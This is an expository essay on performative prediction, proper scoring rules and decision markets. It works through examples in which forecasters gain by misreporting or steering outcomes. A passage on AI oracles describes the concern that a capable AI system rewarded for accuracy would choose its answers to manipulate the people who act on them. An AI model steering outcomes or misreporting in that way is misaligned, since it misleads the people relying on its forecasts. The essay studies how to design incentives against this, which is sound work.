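# Forecasts that change what they forecast: decision markets, performative prediction and AI oracles, and how little they cite one another

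## The shared problem and the three communities that took it up

A performative forecast is a forecast whose publication changes the probability of what it predicts. For example, when a navigation service announces that the motorway will probably jam at five o'clock, some drivers take the back road, and the motorway flows better than predicted. If the service had predicted light traffic, drivers would have switched to the motorway and slowed it down. Economists have argued since the 1920s about whether anyone can forecast correctly under these conditions. A newer question concerns the forecaster's motive. A forecaster who is rewarded for accuracy and knows that the forecast affects the outcome can gain by choosing which outcome to bring about. Researchers in economics and computation, in machine learning and in AI safety have each worked on some version of this question since about 2010,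 largely apart from one another.

Let p be the published probability of a jam, and f(p) the probability of a jam once drivers have read the forecast. The function f is called the *reaction function*. Suppose f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p, so that a jam has a 60% chance if the service forecasts 0% and a 10% chance if it forecasts 100%. If the service publishes 60%, the chance drops to 30%. If it then corrects the forecast to 30%, the chance rises to 45%. A forecast that is still correct after publication, so that f(p) = p, is called a *fixed point*. The only fixed point here is 40%, since 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4.

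Traffic forecasts are self-defeating, meaning that publishing them pushes the outcome away from the forecast, and the reaction function slopes down. A self-fulfilling forecast pulls the outcome towards itself, and the function slopes up. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) give the example of a video platform that displays a clip prominently because its model predicts a visitor will like it, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) traces the difference to two kinds of people: "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do and produce the traffic case, and "trackers", who do what they expect others to do and produce bank runs.

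### The debate of 1928 to 1954

The economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, gave two reasons for pessimism about economic forecasting in a 1928 book on the subject. The first was that an economy is too complex to show regular patterns. The second was the logical problem that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure" (quoted in translation in Friedman 2014, *Fortune Tellers*). Morgenstern illustrated this with Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, who each try to guess what the other will guess, with no natural point at which the guessing stops. Morgenstern thought the problem gets worse with more than two players.

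The example is a little unfair to forecasters. Holmes and Moriarty are in pure conflict, so any definite prediction of where Holmes will get off the train gives one of them a reason to make it false. There may be odds, though, that a forecaster could announce without giving either man a reason to change his plans, and game theory later supplied solutions of this kind.

Twenty years later, the sociologist Robert Merton described the opposite case in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). In his parable, the Last National Bank is sound in 1932 until a rumour of insolvency causes a run, which makes the rumour true. Merton noted that predictions about people, unlike predictions about the orbit of Halley's comet, become part of the situation those people respond to. His definition is narrower than the modern one, since the prophecy has to start out false. Merton was most troubled by the evidence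 such a prophecy leaves behind, because the prophet will cite the actual course of events as proof of having been right all along. A good track record therefore cannot by itself show whether a forecaster foresaw the run or caused it. Merton discussed the self-defeating counterpart, the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote.

Others kept finding the same thing and giving it new names. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, a 2009 chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Analytical Sociology*, lists Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect" (1957), Barry Barnes's "bootstrapped induction" (1983) and Donald MacKenzie's "Barnesian performativity". These rediscoveries began well before the three communities formed.

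Two replies to Morgenstern appeared in 1954. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) studied the price of a commodity whose suppliers base their output on the price they expect. Herbert Simon studied election polls, which can produce a bandwagon for the leader or sympathy for the underdog. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which the forecaster does not share, from public ones, which people read and act on, and asked when a public prediction can still come true. All three concluded that at least one correct public prediction exists whenever the predicted quantity has a lower and an upper limit and the reaction function is continuous, with no sudden jumps.

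For a single probability, a graph shows why a continuous reaction function must have a fixed point. The graph is a square, with the published forecast running from 0 to 1 along the bottom and the resulting probability from 0 to 1 up the side. Forecasts that come true lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The reaction function starts on or above the diagonal at the left edge, because a probability can't be below 0, and ends on or below it at the right edge, because a probability can't be above 1. A continuous curve between those edges must touch the diagonal somewhere, and that point is a fixed point. For forecasts over several outcomes, Brouwer's fixed point theorem from topology proves the same thing. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the result the GMS theorem, after the three economists' initials.

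This refutes Morgenstern's claim of impossibility, as long as the curve is continuous. Three decades later, Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, maintained that in most cases of self-defeating public prediction at least one correct prediction exists in principle. Without continuity, however, there may be none. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, describe policy makers who impose social distancing exactly when the forecast probability of a large epidemic exceeds one half. If the forecast is above one half, they act and the epidemic dies out; otherwise they do nothing and it spreads. The curve jumps across the diagonal, so no single number is correct. Anyone who acts on a threshold or picks the option with the best forecast reacts in this way. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability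 of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

Even when a fixed point exists, the theorem doesn't show how to find it. Palacio-Vera stresses that computing it requires knowing the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the forecast, which a forecaster may never learn. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, showed that a forecaster can do without this knowledge by learning from observed responses, even when the reaction function jumps. This requires that the forecaster may randomise and that correctness means passing a chosen set of statistical tests. In the epidemic example, a forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between forecasts of 49% and 51% will see an epidemic about half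 the time, which roughly matches both forecasts. These forecasts are useless to everybody, and Perdomo proved that forecasts can be correct in this sense and explain none of the variation in outcomes.

There may also be several fixed points. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, return to Merton's subject with a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. If the newspaper prints a probability p, the probability of a run becomes f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9), which equals p at 10%, 60% and 90%. All three forecasts would be perfectly accurate. Depositors and shareholders would care very much which one was printed, but accuracy alone gives the newspaper no reason to prefer 10%.

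The 1954 papers showed that a correct public forecast can exist, but they also left open whether a forecaster paid for accuracy would want to publish it.

### Paying for accuracy

The standard way to pay a forecaster is a *proper scoring rule*: a payment under which reporting one's true belief maximises expected pay, provided the forecast does not affect the event. The rule is *strictly proper* if only the true belief does so. The best-known example is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. The forecaster reports a probability p and afterwards pays a penalty of (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not. When the event has true probability f, the expected penalty is f(1 − p)² + (1 − f)p². Multiply this out, regroup, and it becomes

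(p − f)² + f(1 − f).

The first term is the forecaster's error. The second is the uncertainty of the event, which is zero when the outcome is certain and reaches a maximum of 0.25 for a coin toss. A weather forecaster can't influence the second term, so the only way to reduce the penalty is to bring p as close to f as possible, which proves that the Brier score is strictly proper.

Replace the fixed f by a reaction function f(p) and the proof fails, because the report now appears in both terms. The forecaster can lower the penalty by predicting better, or by making the event easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the first learning and the second *steering*. Putting the newspaper's curve into the formula shows how much the second can matter:

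| Published chance of a run | Chance that then holds | Error term | Uncertainty term | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.003 | 0.051 | 0.054 |

The honest forecasts of 10% and 90% score equally well, although the bank very probably survives in the first case and very probably fails in the second. A newspaper that wanted only a low Brier penalty would publish neither and would instead announce that a run was certain. This would overstate the danger by about five percentage points, but the penalty would be lower because the announcement would leave so little doubt about the outcome.

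The traffic service has the same incentive to misreport, but a much weaker one. Its best report is 42.5%, against a true chance of 38.75%, which lowers the expected penalty from 0.240 to just under 0.239. Some such gain nearly always exists because the error term is at its minimum at a fixed point, so a small misreport barely raises it. The uncertainty term usually has a slope there, so a small step in the right direction lowers it by more than the error term rises. The exceptions are a fixed point at exactly 50%, where uncertainty is at its peak, and a reaction function that is flat at the fixed point. The uncertainty term is the mechanism behind every problem that the three communities went on to study, whether or not they wrote it in this form.

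Econometricians have met a related problem in forecasts of quantities such as inflation. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) considers a forecaster who minimises squared error and knows that a decision maker will react to the forecast. If the forecaster can predict the reaction exactly, the best strategy is to correct for it in full, which leaves the forecast unbiased. If the reaction is uncertain, the best-scoring forecast is generally biased, because accepting some bias makes the outcome less variable.

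The founders of scoring-rule theory knew that they were setting this possibility aside. Boeken and colleagues quote an early paper by the computer scientist John McCarthy (1956), which explicitly assumes that neither the forecaster nor the client "can influence the predicted event". In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled that the paper was about paying a weatherman so that he would reveal his actual probabilities. The assumption suited that example because a weatherman cannot affect the weather. McCarthy also described a second problem in the letter, how to get the weatherman to carry out the experiments that the client would want. His solution was in effect to sell the weatherman the client's business, with a fair side bet on the weather. The idea of giving the adviser a stake in the result reappears in the theory of decision markets.

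### Three communities

The first group to drop McCarthy's assumption in earnest worked where economics and computer science overlap. Its main papers, from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm's in 2010 to those of Yiling Chen and colleagues in 2011 and 2014, appeared at conferences on multi-agent systems and internet economics and in the *ACM Transactions on Economics and Computation*. They study a decision maker who gets a forecast for each available option, from experts or a set of markets, and uses the forecasts to choose one. The forecasts affect the outcome because they affect the choice, and nobody observes how the rejected options would have turned out. The group asked which combinations of payment and decision procedure make truthful reporting the best strategy. It described the problem as one of incentives, since a scoring rule that is proper for a passive observer may not be proper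 for an adviser.

Performative prediction, the machine-learning line, began with a paper by Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2020. They took the word *performativity* from the sociology of markets. Practitioners already knew the symptom as "distribution shift", in which data drift away from what a model learned in training, and they dealt with it by retraining. Perdomo and colleagues asked what happens to a learning method when deploying the model causes the drift, and in particular whether repeated retraining ever settles down. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, who both co-wrote the 2020 paper, concede that the economists' earlier work "was lost on" statistics and machine learning. They also point out that the economists had one central forecast of one aggregate number, whereas a platform makes separate predictions about millions of people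 from a limited family of models, and those predictions can change people's recorded characteristics as well as the outcome.

AI safety researchers came to the problem through the design of an *oracle*, an AI system built only to answer questions or make predictions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom discussed the proposal in the journal *Minds and Machines* in 2012, Bostrom returned to it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and much of the later debate has taken place in preprints and on internet forums. An oracle seems safer than a system that can act. But people act on an oracle's answers, so these researchers asked whether a very capable system, rewarded for accuracy, would choose its answers for their effects. They usually called this *manipulation*, and they had in mind a forecaster far better than its readers at working out f. Oesterheld and colleagues belong to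 this community. They cite the 2020 machine-learning paper for the general setting, then ask the scoring-rule question of which payments lead to honest reports. They add that a superhuman oracle would ideally not think about how to influence the world at all, which is more than either of the other communities asks of a forecaster.

The three lines of research overlap in subject but share almost no vocabulary, so it is worth finding out who read whom. A *citation gap* is a later work's omission of an earlier work from another community that bears directly on its question. Othman and Sandholm wrote in 2010, before the work on performative prediction, so their omission of it is not a gap. The machine-learning researchers writing in 2020 could have cited both the decision-market papers and the oracle papers, and everyone could have cited Morgenstern, Merton and the 1954 theorem. A gap does not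 prove ignorance, because authors also leave out work they know but consider irrelevant. To judge whether a work bears directly on another's question, we must compare what each group proved before counting references.

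## A forecaster advising someone who takes the best-looking option

In *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm gave the first formal treatment of a forecaster whose advice determines what happens next. A decision maker has several options and wants a particular outcome, such as a marketing campaign that meets its sales goal. An expert forecasts how likely each option is to succeed, and the decision maker takes the option with the highest forecast. Othman and Sandholm called this procedure *max*. It is one example of a *decision rule*, which is a procedure that turns forecasts into a choice. Once the result is known, a scoring rule determines the expert's pay. The expert knows the decision rule and cares which option is chosen only because the choice affects that pay.

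In this setting, the expert's forecasts affect which option is chosen, but not the chance that each option would succeed if tried. A correct set of forecasts therefore always exists, though nobody can check the forecasts about the rejected options.

Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm in which A would succeed with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.25. They use the Brier score, written as a negative number so that higher is better.

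| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Option taken | True chance of success | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | A | 50% | −0.25 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | B | 25% | −0.19 |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | B | 25% | −0.26 |

In the first row the expert is honest, the decision maker takes A, and the forecast scored is a 50% chance of success. In the second row the expert understates A's chance, the decision maker takes B, and the forecast for B is exactly right. The expert's score improves and the decision maker's chance of success is halved. The gain comes entirely from the uncertainty term f(1 − f), which is 0.25 for A and 0.1875 for B. The lie isn't penalized because nobody tries A. Overstating B instead, as in the third row, is penalized because the inflated forecast is tested against the outcome. The problem isn't specific to the Brier score. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) retells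 the example with a logarithmic score, and there the same lie raises the expert's expected score from −0.69 to −0.56.

Boeken and colleagues call a set of forecasts *observationally correct* if it is right about every option the decision maker might actually take, and *counterfactually correct* if it is right about the rest. The forecasts of the expert in the second row are observationally correct but not counterfactually correct. An audit would not catch this, because there are no data on the options the decision maker turned down. By contrast, someone could have caught Merton's prophet by inspecting the bank's books before the run.

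The damage can be much worse than in the example. If B had a 1% chance of success, the expert would prefer it even more strongly, because near-certain failure is easy to forecast. If the true chances were 90% and 70%, there would be no conflict, because the better option would also be the more predictable one. Under the Brier score, the conflict arises when the best option's chance of success is closer to 50% than some worse option's.

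### Payments that work for a single expert

Let h(p) be the pay that an honest expert expects when the decision maker takes an option whose chance of success is p. A scoring rule must meet two conditions to work with the max decision rule. It must be strictly proper in the ordinary sense for the option taken, and h must keep rising from p = 0 to p = 1, so that the expert also does better when the decision maker takes a better option. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) restates Othman and Sandholm's positive result in roughly this form, for twice-differentiable rules. The Brier score meets the first condition but not the second, because its h falls until p reaches 0.5 and then rises.

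Every other symmetric rule fails in the same way. A rule is symmetric if swapping the labels "success" and "failure" leaves the pay unchanged. Then h(0.25) must equal h(0.75), so h can't rise throughout. Othman and Sandholm also ruled out a family of asymmetric rules devised by the decision analyst Robert Winkler. These rules move the low point of h from 50% to a chosen baseline, such as the usual frequency of the event, so that forecasters earn most for departing from what everybody already knew. Below the baseline, h still rises as success becomes less likely. With a baseline of 10%, an expert would rather see the decision maker take a 1% option than a 10% one.

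Some rules satisfy both conditions. Othman and Sandholm constructed one that gives the expert a score of 2p − p² if the option succeeds and −p² if it fails, where p is the forecast for the option taken. Since 2p − p² equals 1 − (1 − p)², this is the Brier score with a bonus of 1 for success. If the true chance is f, the expert's expected score is f² − (p − f)². In the example, the expert now has an expected score of 0.25 for being honest and 0.0625 for the lie that leads to B. The bonus gives the expert a stake in the result, much as McCarthy had proposed to do with the weatherman.

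No rule, including this one, can make the expert strictly prefer honesty about everything if the decision maker always takes the option with the highest forecast. Suppose B's true chance is 0.25 and A's is either 0.1 or 0.2. Whichever number the expert reports for A, the decision maker takes B, so the pay for either report doesn't depend on A's true chance. If reporting 0.1 pays at least as well as reporting 0.2, an expert who believes 0.2 loses nothing by reporting 0.1. If it pays less, an expert who believes 0.1 earns more by reporting 0.2.

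Othman and Sandholm therefore settled for a weaker standard, *quasi-strict properness*. Under this standard, the expert can never raise their expected score by lying, and any report that gets the highest expected score is honest about the option taken, although it may be wrong about the others. (Chen and Kash had to amend the original definition because Othman and Sandholm's own rule violated it when two options tied.) This is nearly as good as full honesty for a decision maker who only wants to choose well, because the expert's expected score is strictly lower if a worse option is chosen. It is much less good for someone who also wants a runner-up. If the chosen developer quits or the chosen site floods, the remaining forecasts may be worthless.

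This repair requires whoever writes the payment rule to know what the decision maker wants. Hudson points out that symmetric rules are attractive precisely because they avoid this requirement. It is trivial when the only outcomes are success and failure, but real decisions have many outcomes. Chen and Kash extend the rule to that case by assigning each outcome a utility, with none below zero. If U is the expected utility that the forecast implies for the chosen option, and u is the utility of the outcome that occurs, the expert receives 2Uu − U². They class this rule as quasi-strictly proper, but with three or more outcomes it guarantees only that the expert reports U honestly, not the full forecast. Suppose a television network values a small, middling or large audience at 0, 0.5 and 1. A forecast that the audience will certainly be middling and one that gives even odds of small and large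 both imply U = 0.5, so they earn the same pay whatever happens.

The expert can also gain by exaggerating when the options differ in cost. Suppose B is more expensive than A, so the decision maker wants it only if its chance of success is at least ten points higher. The true chances are 0.5 for A and 0.55 for B. Under Othman and Sandholm's rule, an honest expert expects a payment of 0.25, because the decision maker takes A. Reporting 0.61 for B makes the decision maker take B instead and raises the expert's expected payment to 0.30. Othman and Sandholm proved that a payment rule of their kind can work only if the decision maker switches between options exactly where the two options' forecasts are equal. Chen and Kash removed this restriction by letting the payment depend on which option the decision maker took. One solution in this case is to pay for A as if its chance of success were ten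 points higher. The honest expert then expects 0.36, which is more than the 0.30 expected from exaggerating.

### Hanson's decision markets

All of this concerns one expert, but the proposal that Othman and Sandholm wanted to test involved a crowd. The economist Robin Hanson recalls in *My Best Idea* (2026), a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, that he first posted the idea of *decision markets* on 25 April 1996. He later called the idea "futarchy" when applied to government. The organiser opens one betting market for each option, in which people bet on what will happen if the decision maker takes that option. The prices serve as forecasts. After the decision, the organiser settles the bets on the chosen option by the outcome and voids the rest. Hanson hoped that prices would pool what many people know, as they do in other speculative markets. According to *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations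 for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014), he proposed the scheme without analysing its incentives.

Othman and Sandholm studied a version run by an automated market maker, a program that publishes a current forecast for each option and lets anyone change it. A trader who changes a forecast is later paid the score of the new forecast minus the score of the old one. When these payments are added up, all the scores cancel except those of the first and last forecasts, so the organiser's total payment doesn't grow with the number of traders. In an ordinary prediction market, subtracting the old forecast's score doesn't affect a trader's incentive to be honest, because nothing the trader does can change that score.

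In a decision market, a trader who knows that an option is overrated may have to get it chosen in order to profit from that knowledge. Chen and colleagues imagine a company choosing between solar and wind power, where the market puts the chance of a profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader knows that solar's true chance is only 1/3 and agrees with the market about wind, so wind is the better investment. If the trader corrects only the solar forecast, the company invests in wind, the organiser voids the solar market, and the trader earns nothing. If the trader also falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar and the trader expects to earn 2/9.

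That example uses a symmetric scoring rule, so one might hope that a success bonus would fix it. It doesn't, and the algebra shows why. Under Othman and Sandholm's rule, the new forecast p earns f² − (p − f)² in expectation. The old forecast q would have earned f² − (q − f)², and the trader receives the difference:

(q − f)² − (p − f)².

The f² term cancels because the trader collects the bonus if the option succeeds but pays back the same bonus on behalf of the previous forecast. The trader therefore has no stake in the option's success, and is rewarded for the size of the correction only if the decision maker takes the corrected option.

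Chen and Kash restate an example from Othman and Sandholm that shows how a trader can exploit this. The market's forecasts are 0.8 for A, which is correct, and 0.3 for B, whose true chance is 0.75. If the trader honestly corrects B to 0.75, the decision maker still takes A and the trader earns nothing. If the trader overshoots and moves B to 0.81, the decision maker takes B, which is five percentage points worse than A, and the trader expects to earn 0.45² − 0.06², or about 0.20. Othman and Sandholm proved that under max, every scoring rule has some prices and beliefs at which a trader gains by exaggerating the prospects of a worse option. The trader needs an option that the market badly underrates and that is only slightly worse than the best one, so that the correction earns a lot and the overshoot loses little. A trader can still profit honestly in some cases, for instance by correcting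 the forecast for the best option when the market has underrated it. Brown and McCormick (2026), in *Carroll Mechanisms*, stress that the manipulator can be neutral and fully informed, so keeping out ignorant traders and those with outside interests would not solve the problem.

The trader could earn slightly more by correcting B to exactly 0.75 and pushing A down to 0.7, but would lose money on the false report if somebody later restored A's forecast and the decision maker took A. Chen and Kash note that exaggerating B is safe, because the organiser voids the bet on B if the decision maker takes A. The decision maker also can't count on the next trader to correct B's forecast. Someone who knows the true chances and moves B back to 0.75 earns nothing, because the decision maker then takes A, whose price was already correct.

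### Pay that depends on the last trade

In a prediction market, a trader's expected pay for a forecast is fixed as soon as the trader makes it. In a decision market, as Chen, Kash and colleagues point out in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, it may not be fixed until the market closes. The final prices determine the choice, and the choice determines which bets count. A trader who corrects B's forecast in the morning therefore has to guess what A's final forecast will be in the evening. A single expert doesn't have this problem, because the expert's own report is the final one.

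Othman and Sandholm avoided the guessing by studying the last trader or, equivalently, traders who all act as if they were last. Chen and Kash also consider a trader who believes that the final prices will be right whatever any one person does. Such a trader sees no way to influence the decision and would report honestly under any ordinary strictly proper rule. But that belief is hard to justify when the last trader may be facing prices like those in the example.

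Hanson's writing on the weaknesses of decision markets mostly concerns a different problem, which *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* calls "decision selection bias". It arises when new information comes out after traders have set the prices and before the decision maker chooses. If a company will dismiss its chief executive only after bad news, the share price conditional on dismissal will be low even if dismissal would help. This can happen even when every trader is honest. One remedy in *Decision Selection Bias*, another Overcoming Bias post, is to let the market prices decide directly, which removes the gap between what traders know and what the decision maker knows. But it also recreates the conditions of Othman and Sandholm's theorem, in which whoever trades last can tip the choice.

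Othman and Sandholm responded to their own result by designing market makers that minimise the gain from manipulation. Chen and Kash suggest occasionally choosing a trader at random, perhaps once an hour, and paying that trader for the new forecast without subtracting the old one's score. This restores the success bonus and with it the single expert's incentives, but each such offer adds to the organiser's possible losses. Others gave up the max rule and had the decision maker choose partly at random.

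It is less clear how often real traders would find and use these manipulations. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) simulated three learning agents trading under max, a case nobody had examined before. The resulting decisions were about as good as in a market with randomised choice, although the first agent to trade earned far more than the others. Agents that learn by trial and error may miss manipulations that a trader who had read the theorem would use.

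## Choosing partly at random, or paying for results

An expert can lie without penalty about an option that nobody will try. In 2011 Chen and Kash, for a single expert, and Chen and colleagues, for markets, solved this problem by having the decision maker give every option some chance of being chosen. A second solution is to have the expert recommend one option and receive a share of whatever it brings in, though the decision maker then gives up learning about every option.

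### Dividing the score by the probability

Suppose the decision maker takes the option with the higher forecast nine times out of ten and the other option one time in ten. This alone doesn't remove the incentive to lie in the example where A would succeed with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.25. With the ordinary Brier score, an honest expert expects a score of 0.9 × (−0.25) + 0.1 × (−0.1875), or about −0.244. An expert who understates A's chance as 0.20 expects about −0.203, which is better, because the decision maker then takes A, and so tests the lie, only one time in ten.

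The decision maker also has to divide the score by the probability with which they took the option. Let a and b be the probabilities of taking A and B, and let S(A) and S(B) be the scores that the two forecasts would earn on average if somebody tried both options. The expert receives a score divided by a when the decision maker takes A, and a score divided by b when the decision maker takes B. So

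expected payment = a × S(A)/a + b × S(B)/b

= S(A) + S(B).

The probabilities cancel for any number of options. On average, the expert earns what they would earn if the decision maker could try every option and score every forecast. The forecasts still influence the choice, but the expert can't profit from that influence. If the original scoring rule is strictly proper, the expert does best on average only by reporting honestly on every option.

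In the example, honest reports now have an expected score of −0.25 − 0.1875 = −0.4375. With the lie, the expected score is −0.34 for A and −0.1875 for B, or −0.5275 in total. The lie lowers the expert's expected score by 0.09, the squared error in the forecast for A.

Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will neglect the questions that the assistant rarely picks. But if the assistant might pick any question, and gives the rarely picked ones proportionally more weight, each student's expected mark is the same as if the assistant had graded everything.

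The division also works in a market. Under the max rule, the trader gained by pushing B's forecast from 0.3 to 0.81 instead of correcting it to 0.75. With random choice and division, the honest correction earns 0.2025 in expectation and the overshoot earns 0.1989. Later trades don't change either figure, so an early trader no longer has to guess later prices.

Chen and Kash had come close to this result. They devised a payment that makes honesty strictly best for a single expert when the decision maker chooses each option with a probability proportional to its forecast, but they found that it fails in a market. If the forecasts are 0.8 and 0.7 and the next trader knows that both are right, that trader does best by changing both to 0.75, which erases the information about which option is better. A later trader with the same beliefs has no reason to change them back. Chen and Kash asked whether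 any randomised rule would give traders good incentives. Dividing by the probability of choice answered their question.

The guarantee applies to one trade at a time. Someone who trades repeatedly may still mislead the others first and profit from correcting them later, as in an ordinary prediction market. Chen and colleagues argue that prices will come to reflect everything the traders know if their information about each option is independent of the other options. They left open the case of related options, which is probably more common. For example, a trader who knows that a company's engineers are good knows something about both its solar and its wind projects.

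### How much randomness the theorems require

Chen and colleagues proved in 2011 that a market's payment rule can make honesty strictly best for every trade if and only if every option has some chance of being chosen, whatever the final forecasts are. As under max, if nobody will try an option, a trader's pay can't depend on the truth about it. They also showed that, for payment rules without sudden jumps, the payments must grow as the probability of an option shrinks, so the large multipliers are unavoidable.

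The requirement is slightly weaker for a single expert, whose own report sets the probabilities. Under Chen and Kash's proportional rule, an option that the expert calls certain to fail has no chance of being chosen, and honesty is still strictly best. But Chen and colleagues proved in 2014 that such reports must be rare exceptions, in the sense that every report that rules an option out is arbitrarily close to one that leaves every option some chance. They doubt that the exception has any practical use.

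No theorem sets a minimum probability, so the decision maker can take the best option with a probability as close to one as they like. The table shows what happens in the example as the chance of taking B falls.

| Chance of taking B | Overall chance of success | Multiplier on B's score | Honest expert's largest possible penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47.5% | 10 | 5.6 |
| 1% | 49.75% | 100 | 56 |
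| 0.1% | 49.975% | 1,000 | 563 |

Always taking A would succeed 50% of the time, so keeping reports honest lowers the success rate by 2.5 percentage points in the first row, and the loss soon becomes negligible. The honest expert's expected score is −0.4375 in every row, but the risk grows. An expert who honestly gave B a 25% chance receives the largest penalty when the decision maker happens to take B and it succeeds, which in the last row happens about once in 4,000 decisions. The theorems assume that experts care only about their average pay, and a real expert might well refuse the contract.

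The organiser of a market has the same problem. Chen and colleagues showed that if the probability of some option can come arbitrarily close to zero, there is no limit to what the organiser might have to pay. They suggest finding the smallest probability that the organiser can afford to give an option by dividing the most the organiser could owe on it, before any multiplication, by the budget. Suppose one point of Brier score is worth $1,000 and the market for B opens at 50% and closes at 25%. If the decision maker takes B and it fails, the organiser owes $187.50 before multiplication. A budget of $3,750 allows a probability of 5%, and a probability of 1% requires $18,750. The remaining probability goes to the best option.

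### Who would keep the promise, and who would bear the risk

Once the forecasts are in, the decision maker has an incentive to skip the lottery and take the best option. Experts who foresee this have the same incentives to lie as under the max rule. Chen and colleagues discuss a project manager who would have to risk hiring the slower of two developers, and concede that this is "simply not credible behavior". Their 2014 article relaxes the requirement a little, so that the decision maker needn't announce the probabilities in advance as long as the experts believe that every option has a chance of being chosen and that the payments will match.

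That belief is hard to earn when the probabilities are small. A manager who hires the slower developer 1% of the time will usually look the same, even after dozens of decisions, as one who never does. A public draw run by an outsider would settle the doubt, but some options are too bad to enter in any draw. A hospital can't give a treatment that its doctors think dangerous to one patient in a hundred in order to keep its forecasters honest. (Designers of AI oracles later proposed a milder form of randomness, in which the system's answer is occasionally hidden from everyone.)

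The promise is easier to believe when the choice already involves a lottery for other reasons. Monroe and Waggoner (2024), in *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions*, study a group choosing a project, whose members have both preferences and information about how the project would affect outsiders. The members first forecast those effects and then buy votes, at a cost that rises with the square of the number bought. A project is then picked at random, and every project has some chance, with better odds for those with more votes. They divide the forecasters' payments by these odds, so that nobody can raise their forecasting income by voting for a particular project.

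The risk from large payments can't be removed, but it can be moved from one party to another. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) turns the scheme into a market in shares. Each share is tied to an option and an outcome. If the decision maker takes that option and that outcome follows, the share pays $1 divided by the probability of choosing that option. Otherwise it pays nothing, and traders get no refund on shares in rejected options. Traders expect the same profit as under the scoring version, but they can never lose more than they paid for their shares.

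The organiser takes on the difference. In one of Wang and Pfeiffer's examples, a trader moves the forecast for one option from 50% to 88% and for another from 50% to 27%. If the decision maker takes the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.1, the trader could lose up to $6.20 under the scoring version but only $2.05 with shares. The organiser's largest possible loss on these trades rises from $3.80 to about $7.90. The organiser also can't know a limit on its total losses in advance, because traders may buy any number of shares. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that outside insurers could take on some of this risk, probably for a fee.

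### Paying for a recommendation

A decision maker who only wants to choose well doesn't need forecasts about the options they reject. So Chen and colleagues also consider asking one expert which option to take and paying that expert a percentage of the profit. If success is worth $1 million and the share is 1%, an expert who gives A a 50% chance of success and B a 25% chance expects $5,000 from recommending A and $2,500 from recommending B. The decision maker can follow the advice every time, without a lottery or multipliers.

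They proved that a payment rule can always elicit the best recommendation if and only if a convex function can represent the decision maker's preferences over the possible distributions of outcomes. This condition holds for anyone who maximises an expected value, but not for someone who would rather toss a coin between two options than choose either outright.

Paying the expert a flat percentage reveals which option is best but not how good it is. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2020) shows how to learn that as well. The decision maker offers shares in the project at a steadily rising price, and the expert keeps buying until the next share would cost more than it is worth. The number of shares bought reveals the project's expected value. Caspar Oesterheld later co-wrote the paper on the newspaper and the bank run.

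Othman and Sandholm's success bonus is a scheme of this kind. Their rule pays 2p − p² for a success and −p² for a failure. This amounts to selling the expert 2p shares, each worth 1 if the option succeeds, for a total price of p². After those 2p shares, the next one costs p. An expert who believes that A has a 0.5 chance therefore stops after one share, paying 0.25 for a share they value at 0.5.

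Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that, apart from some edge cases, no scheme can reward the expert for any further detail about the outcome without sometimes making it more profitable to recommend a worse option. Suppose the television network must choose between a programme that will certainly draw a middling audience and one with even odds of a small or a large audience, and it values the two programmes equally. With a bonus for precise audience forecasts, the expert would earn more by recommending the predictable programme. That would still be true if the other programme were improved very slightly, even though it would then be the better choice. Reducing the bonus doesn't solve the problem, because the improvement could always be too small to outweigh it.

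So the decision maker learns only the best option and its expected value. They get no reliable numbers for the other options, or for particular outcomes of the recommended one, such as the chance of a disaster. Random choice gives the decision maker all of these. Splitting the job between two experts can recover some of this detail, as in an example from Oesterheld and Conitzer. One expert picks the option and receives a share of the result, while the other forecasts the outcome and is paid by an ordinary Brier score. This works as long as nothing the second expert reports can overturn the first one's choice.

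Consulting several experts about the choice itself is harder. Oesterheld and Conitzer showed that if each expert might hold any information, no expert can be allowed to profit from the project's failure. This rules out short-selling, and so the usual decision market, where a trader who lowers a forecast is betting on failure. It also rules out paying experts by how much their evidence changed the decision. An expert whose evidence turns out to be worthless will still expect to earn something. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest setting the size of each expert's stake beforehand, based on how useful that expert's information is likely to be.

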